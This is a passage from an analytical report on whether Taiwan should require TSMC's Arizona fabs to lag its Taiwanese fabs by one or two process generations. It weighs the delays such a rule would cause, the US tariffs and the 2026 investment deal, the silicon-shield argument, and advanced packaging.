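The result would be much the same today. When CNA reported the sixth approval on 2 July 2026, N2 was the newest node in volume production in Taiwan. On that day, an N3 fab in Arizona was one generation behind and an N2 fab was level with Taiwan. TSMC could meet an N-2 rule measured at approval only by asking for money to build N5 or N4 fabs, which its American customers need less and less. If the ministry applies a generation gap at all, it almost certainly measures it at the start of production.

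A single check at that point would miss later upgrades. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported that TSMC is converting some 5-nanometre capacity in Taiwan to 3-nanometre production. TSMC could in principle do the same in Arizona.

### What N-2 would delay

The next table shows how long each fab would have to wait if the government enforced N-2 strictly, with both processes measured at the start of volume production. It uses mid-2028 for A14. TSMC has not given a date for the generation after A14, but 2031 is a reasonable guess, since the gap between N3 and N2 was about three years and the gap between N2 and A14 is slightly shorter. The middle column counts A16 and A12 each as its own generation.

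| Arizona fab and node | If A16 is its own generation | If A16 belongs with N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Second, N3 | No delay | Waits for A14: nine months to a year |
| Third, N2 | Waits for A14: a few months at most | Waits for A14's successor: about three years |
| Third, A16 | Waits for A12: about a year | Waits for A14's successor: about three years |

These delays would shrink if TSMC started the third fab after 2028. For example, if it began A16 production there in 2030, A12 would already be running in Taiwan. The fab would then comply if A16 and A12 counted as separate generations, but it would still have to wait about a year if A16 were grouped with N2.

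The delays affect when a fab can use a process, but not necessarily when it can open. Once A14 was in production in Taiwan, TSMC could open the third fab with N3 and switch to N2 or A16 when the rule allowed. TSMC is short of N3 capacity, so it could use the extra output. The second fab has a worse fallback. Until A14 was in production, it could make only N4 or N5 chips, and TSMC is already moving capacity away from that generation.

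Tom's Hardware estimated that N-2 might keep overseas fabs two to four years behind TSMC's best technology. The lag would be longer if A16 counted as the same generation as N2. N3, which entered volume production in Taiwan at the end of 2022, could not start in Arizona until mid-2028, five and a half years later. A14 production in Arizona probably could not start until about 2034.

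## American demands in 2025 and 2026 and the case for and against a limit

While Taiwanese officials argued over how far TSMC's Arizona fabs should lag behind those in Taiwan, the US government was pressing the company to build much more in Arizona. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that when TSMC announced its US$100 billion pledge in March 2025, President Donald Trump said the company could avoid high tariffs by investing. J.W. Kuo responded that TSMC would not make its most advanced chips in the United States the following year. Taiwan's presidential office promised to keep the most advanced chipmaking technology in Taiwan, according to a second Taipei Times report.

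### A small tariff and a larger threat

Trump carried out part of the threat on 14 January 2026 by putting a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced AI chips and products containing them. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that endanger national security. The measure, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, government and several other uses.

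Data centres buy most of these chips, so the duty had little effect. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that importers paid little or no duty on the US$143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026.

The larger threat was a second phase of broader chip tariffs. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had recommended imposing them at a "significant" rate once trade talks ended, with lower rates for companies that invested in American production. In September 2026 he said that companies producing in the United States would pay no duty and that others should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Trump had not imposed the broader tariffs by late November.

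One reason for the delay may be that American companies would pay much of the cost. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, that ending the data-centre exemption would cost about US$90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The group has an interest in a high figure, but data-centre operators do have few other places to buy these chips, and this dependence limits how hard Trump can press Taiwan.

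### The January 2026 deal

The two governments' unofficial embassies signed a memorandum of understanding on 15 January 2026. Its main terms, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, are these:

- Taiwanese chip and technology companies will invest at least US$250 billion in the United States.
- Taiwan will provide at least US$250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment by its companies.
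- The United States will charge no more than 15% under its general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods.
- Taiwanese chipmakers that build in the United States may import a quota of chips free of any future Section 232 duty.

The quota depends on how much American capacity a company builds. During the approved construction period, the company may import 2.5 times its planned capacity duty-free, and it pays a reduced rate on anything above that. Once the project is finished, the quota falls to 1.5 times the new capacity. A company with new fabs making 100,000 wafers a month could then import the equivalent of another 150,000 a month. If it sold all its American output in the United States, 40% of its duty-free supply there would be American-made.

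The Commerce Department's summary does not mention process nodes, and neither does USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, which describes the formal trade agreement that followed in February. On the published terms, a wafer of N3 capacity in Arizona counts as much toward the quota as a wafer of A16 capacity. Neither N-1 nor N-2 would in itself break the deal, though either could reduce the quota if it led TSMC to build less.

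Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said in January that the two sides had not settled the final chip tariff rates and quotas, and that the memorandum set no deadline for the US$250 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026). The governments describe the credit guarantees differently. The Commerce Department promises "at least" US$250 billion, while Taiwan's cabinet speaks of supporting loans of up to that amount. In September, Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce another US$20 billion to US$30 billion of investment, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026).

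In February the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the reciprocal tariffs. Taiwan's cabinet says the ruling affected neither the memorandum nor Section 232, according to 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026). The US Trade Representative (USTR) has been rebuilding the general tariffs under another law, and in November proposed a rate of up to 15% for Taiwan. 張 (2026) reported in *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15%* that the proposal would exempt semiconductors.

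USTR also reserved the option of a 25% tariff on all Taiwanese goods if it is dissatisfied with Taiwan's commitments. Taiwan's cabinet is confident that the rate will stay at 15%. But the option lets Washington punish Taiwan in a way that would hurt makers of traditional industrial and farm goods, who have no say over where TSMC puts its newest node.

### Five targets for five different things

American officials have named several targets for the share of chipmaking they want. The figures look alike but measure different things.

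| Date (2026) | Official | Target | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Lutnick | 40% | Taiwan's chip supply chain |
| Early July | Trump | 50% | The chip market, by the end of his term |
| Early July | Trump | 40 to 60% | Chip manufacturing, by the end of his term |
| October | Trump | 50% | The world's chip capacity, within a short time |
| December | Lutnick | 50% | Chips used in the United States |

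Focus Taiwan reported the January figure, and TechNews and CNA reported the July figures. The October figure comes from Newtalk's report of a rally in Arizona, and the last figure comes from EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand*.

The Commerce Department estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors. Lutnick's December target, half of American demand, would therefore be about an eighth of world output. Trump's October target, half of world output, is about four times as large. The department also puts the American share of world wafer fabrication in 2024 at less than 10%. Fabs take too long to build for anyone to raise that share to 50% before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

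Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin said in January that Lutnick's 40% "would not happen" even under the new deal, according to Focus Taiwan's paraphrase. His ministry projected that Taiwan would still make about 80% of chips at 5 nanometres and below in 2036. That would leave about 20% for Arizona and everywhere else, half of Lutnick's figure, although his figure is a share of the supply chain, which is not quite the same as a share of advanced chips.

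Kung responded to Trump in July that TSMC had 16 fabs and advanced packaging sites under construction or planned in Taiwan, and that the United States could never reach that number, according to TechNews 科技新報's *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠* (2026). Two weeks later, TSMC enlarged its American plan to 12 facilities. The gap is smaller than Kung suggested, but the comparison still favours Taiwan because he left out the plants already running there. The 80% projection also predates the new pledge, so it may now be a little high.

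### The July pledge and the "three priorities"

On 16 July 2026 TSMC pledged another US$100 billion for Arizona, where it expected to build four more fabs for chips at 2 nanometres and below, according to Chan (2026) in *Taiwan's chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion*. The Commerce Department did not mention the node in its announcement, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*.

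Lutnick credited the January deal for the investment, while C.C. Wei credited "strong multi-year demand" from American customers. Both probably played a part. Demand was strong enough to justify new fabs somewhere, since TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget that day to between US$60 billion and US$64 billion. But demand alone does not explain why TSMC chose Arizona, and the promise of duty-free quotas may have helped persuade it.

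Taiwan's cabinet spokesperson, Li Hui-chih, responded the same evening that the pledge was the company's own investment decision and that the government respected it. Like the economics ministry, she listed "three priorities": keeping the largest manufacturing capacity, the most advanced technology and the most complete technology industry in Taiwan. In her statement in Chinese, she did not mention N-1, N-2 or any other generation gap.

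These aims have no thresholds or penalties. TSMC could meet the capacity aim by keeping anywhere from a bare majority to nearly all of its output in Taiwan. The technology aim is looser than it sounds. If TSMC ran its newest node in Tainan and Phoenix at the same time, the technology would still have "stayed" in Taiwan, though N-1 would forbid it. Li added that the government would examine the plans through its usual investment review, so the economics ministry could still attach a stricter condition.

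The three priorities cover how much TSMC makes in each country, which a generation gap leaves out. That matters to the argument for a limit, which holds only if foreign dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island, this dependence rests on the newest node, and a legal gap would preserve it better than TSMC's own interests do.

### Whether dependence protects Taiwan

Dependence on its chips could protect Taiwan. China might hold back from an attack that would cut off chips its own economy needs, or the United States might defend Taiwan because it could not do without TSMC.

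Keeping the newest node in Taiwan has little effect on China's interests. American export controls already keep most of the newest AI chips out of China, so Chinese industry relies on Taiwan mainly for older chips, which neither N-1 nor N-2 would reserve for the island. A limit on TSMC's Arizona fabs therefore has to work mostly through its effect on American interests.

The United States depends on imported chips. In his January proclamation, Trump accepted the Commerce Department's finding that the country fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires, and that losing imports could strain its industry and armed forces. He treated this dependence as a threat to national security and set out to reduce it. Dependence gives the United States a reason to defend Taiwan, but it also gives it a reason to move the fabs, which would be cheaper than fighting a war. A limit would slow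 that move, but it might also convince American officials that they need other suppliers.

Critics of the Arizona plan fear that the United States will lose interest in Taiwan once it can make its own chips. Focus Taiwan reported this concern in January, along with the fear that Taiwan's own industry would hollow out, and noted that Cheng did not address American defence. The fear of losing American interest is reasonable, since Lutnick and Trump have said they want to rely less on Taiwan. Legislators from the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party raised a similar concern in 2025 when they asked ministers what would stay in Taiwan.

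Li answered that investment abroad strengthens Taiwan's strategic position. On this view, Taiwan is safer as a close partner than as a bottleneck. The trade agreement offers some support for this, since in it the United States ties Taiwan's tariff treatment to its "economic and national security alignment". However, preferential tariffs are a much weaker commitment than a promise to fight for Taiwan.

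History can't settle whether Taiwan's chip industry deters a Chinese invasion. China has not invaded since TSMC came to lead the industry, but it had not invaded before then either, and the difficulty of an invasion and fear of the American military could explain this on their own. The silicon shield is plausibly one deterrent among several, but nobody has shown that its strength depends on whether TSMC's Arizona fabs are one generation behind Taiwan's or two.

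### The newest node, capacity and packaging

Even if dependence protects Taiwan, the newest node may be the wrong thing to guard. N2 brought in only 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If TSMC moved all its N3 production to Arizona and kept N2 at home, it would comply with N-1, but Taiwan would lose the production that brings in a third of the company's wafer revenue. If TSMC instead made N2 in both countries but kept 80% of all advanced production in Taiwan, it would break N-1, even though the United States would still depend heavily on the island.

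Supporters of a gap can reply that 8% understates the importance of a new node. N2's share nearly tripled in one quarter, and designers of the next AI processors need to know where they can have them made. Engineers also learn most about a process in its first years of production, so the country that starts each node gains those skills before the other. These are good reasons to care about where a process starts, but they support a limit only as an addition to a large share of capacity.

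Research staff may matter more than either. They develop the next node, and Wu Cheng-wen had already doubted that a rule about nodes could contain engineers' knowledge. Unnamed industry figures told 三立新聞網 that Taiwan would remain TSMC's core research base and that the company would develop its 1.4-nanometre process there (*加碼對美投資！台積電擴建2奈米*, 2026). But a generation gap limits only what a fab may produce, so it would not stop TSMC from developing future processes at its planned Arizona research centre (TSMC, 2025).

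Advanced packaging is a more immediate reason for dependence. A large AI processor needs very fast access to memory, so TSMC mounts the processor and stacks of memory side by side on a layer of dense wiring, a method it calls CoWoS. A finished wafer of AI processors is of little use to a data centre without this step.

TSMC plans to open its first Arizona packaging plant by 2029. Until it opens, TSMC must send AI processors made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging or find another company that can package them. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore delay AI chips fabricated in Phoenix, whatever their node.

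This dependence will shrink as TSMC opens its packaging plants in Arizona. How much it shrinks depends on the plants' size and opening dates, since TSMC is also expanding its packaging in Taiwan. Neither N-1 nor N-2 would slow this change because both apply only to process nodes, which is a serious gap if the purpose of a limit is to keep Americans dependent on Taiwan.

### A legal gap or TSMC's own interest

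As heise pointed out, N-1 would change little in practice, because TSMC already prefers to start each process near its research centres in Taiwan. TSMC also builds faster at home. Industry figures told 三立新聞網 that its Kaohsiung plant took two years from announcement to mass production, while the first Arizona fab took about four years from the ministry's approval.

A rule could still be useful if those incentives changed. For example, Trump could offer a lower tariff for 2-nanometre chips made in Arizona before A14 is ready in Taiwan, or a large customer could offer to pay for an early start. TSMC might find it easier to refuse if it could point to a law. The best argument for N-1 is probably that it would do almost no harm in normal times and would protect the company under pressure.

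N-1 would give TSMC an excuse to refuse American demands only if ministers found the rule hard to waive, but Article 22 leaves the decision to the ministry even once it is in force. American officials who could not persuade TSMC would turn to the Taiwanese government, which might give way sooner than the company because it wants lower tariffs for its exporters and American support for its defence. Ministers have also avoided specifying how large the technology gap between domestic and overseas fabs must be.

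A legal gap also does little about hollowing out, the fear that Taiwan will lose jobs and investment. Cheng said the American projects were "not an industrial relocation but an extension and expansion" of the sector. Li pointed to the industry's output, which rose from about NT$4.3 trillion in 2023 to NT$6.5 trillion in 2025 and may reach NT$8.4 trillion in 2026. The industry has not shrunk so far, but as Focus Taiwan noted, TSMC began investing heavily abroad only recently, and its fabs in the United States and Japan still account for a small part of its revenue. AI demand drove the growth before most of the overseas fabs had opened.

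The size of TSMC's American plan explains why people fear it will hollow out Taiwan's chip industry. Spread over ten years, the US$265 billion would take a little over two-fifths of TSMC's annual capital budget if that budget stayed at its 2026 level. The real share should be lower, because the company has already spent part of the money and its budget will probably keep growing. It is also building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. TSMC could spend the full amount and still comply with N-1, so people who fear hollowing out have more reason to watch its investment in Taiwan than the gap between its nodes there and overseas.

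### What a limit could cost

If the government chose N-1, the limit would probably not delay the Arizona fabs, but a strict N-2 rule could hold back 2-nanometre production there by up to about three years. That would affect the July pledge most, because TSMC intends the four fabs in that pledge for the nodes that the rule would delay.

American customers could still buy the chips from Taiwan, so TSMC would not lose all of those orders. It would lose some if customers insisted on American production because of tariffs or fear of war. The obvious alternatives would be Samsung and Intel, which both have fabs in the United States. Moving a design to another company's fabs takes work, which protects TSMC for a while, but a three-year delay would give a customer enough time to do it.

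The tariff risk is harder to judge. According to 張, USTR's complaints about Taiwan in November concerned subsidies, state-led research, labour rights and similar matters, not limits on exporting technology. American officials may not object to a gap that changes nothing in Arizona, but they would very likely respond if N-2 delayed fabs that Trump had already boasted about. Section 232 allows a president to take further action if an agreement "is not being carried out, or is ineffective", without having to prove that Taiwan had broken a written term.

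TSMC does not appear to have publicly opposed N-1 or N-2. Its executives have mostly responded to the opposite worry, that the company is moving too much abroad. In March 2025 co-chief operating officer Y.P. Chyn said at the new Kaohsiung fab that TSMC would keep expanding in Taiwan, according to Reuters' *TSMC affirms commitment to Taiwan with new domestic fab amid overseas expansion*. The trade group that warned about data-centre costs was objecting to American tariffs, not to a Taiwanese limit.

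The doubts about a limit have come instead from officials, such as Kuo and Wu, and from the press. TSMC's silence does not necessarily mean it agrees with the limit. It needs the ministry's approval for each large payment to Arizona, and it has little reason to publicly oppose a rule that has not yet stopped it from doing anything.
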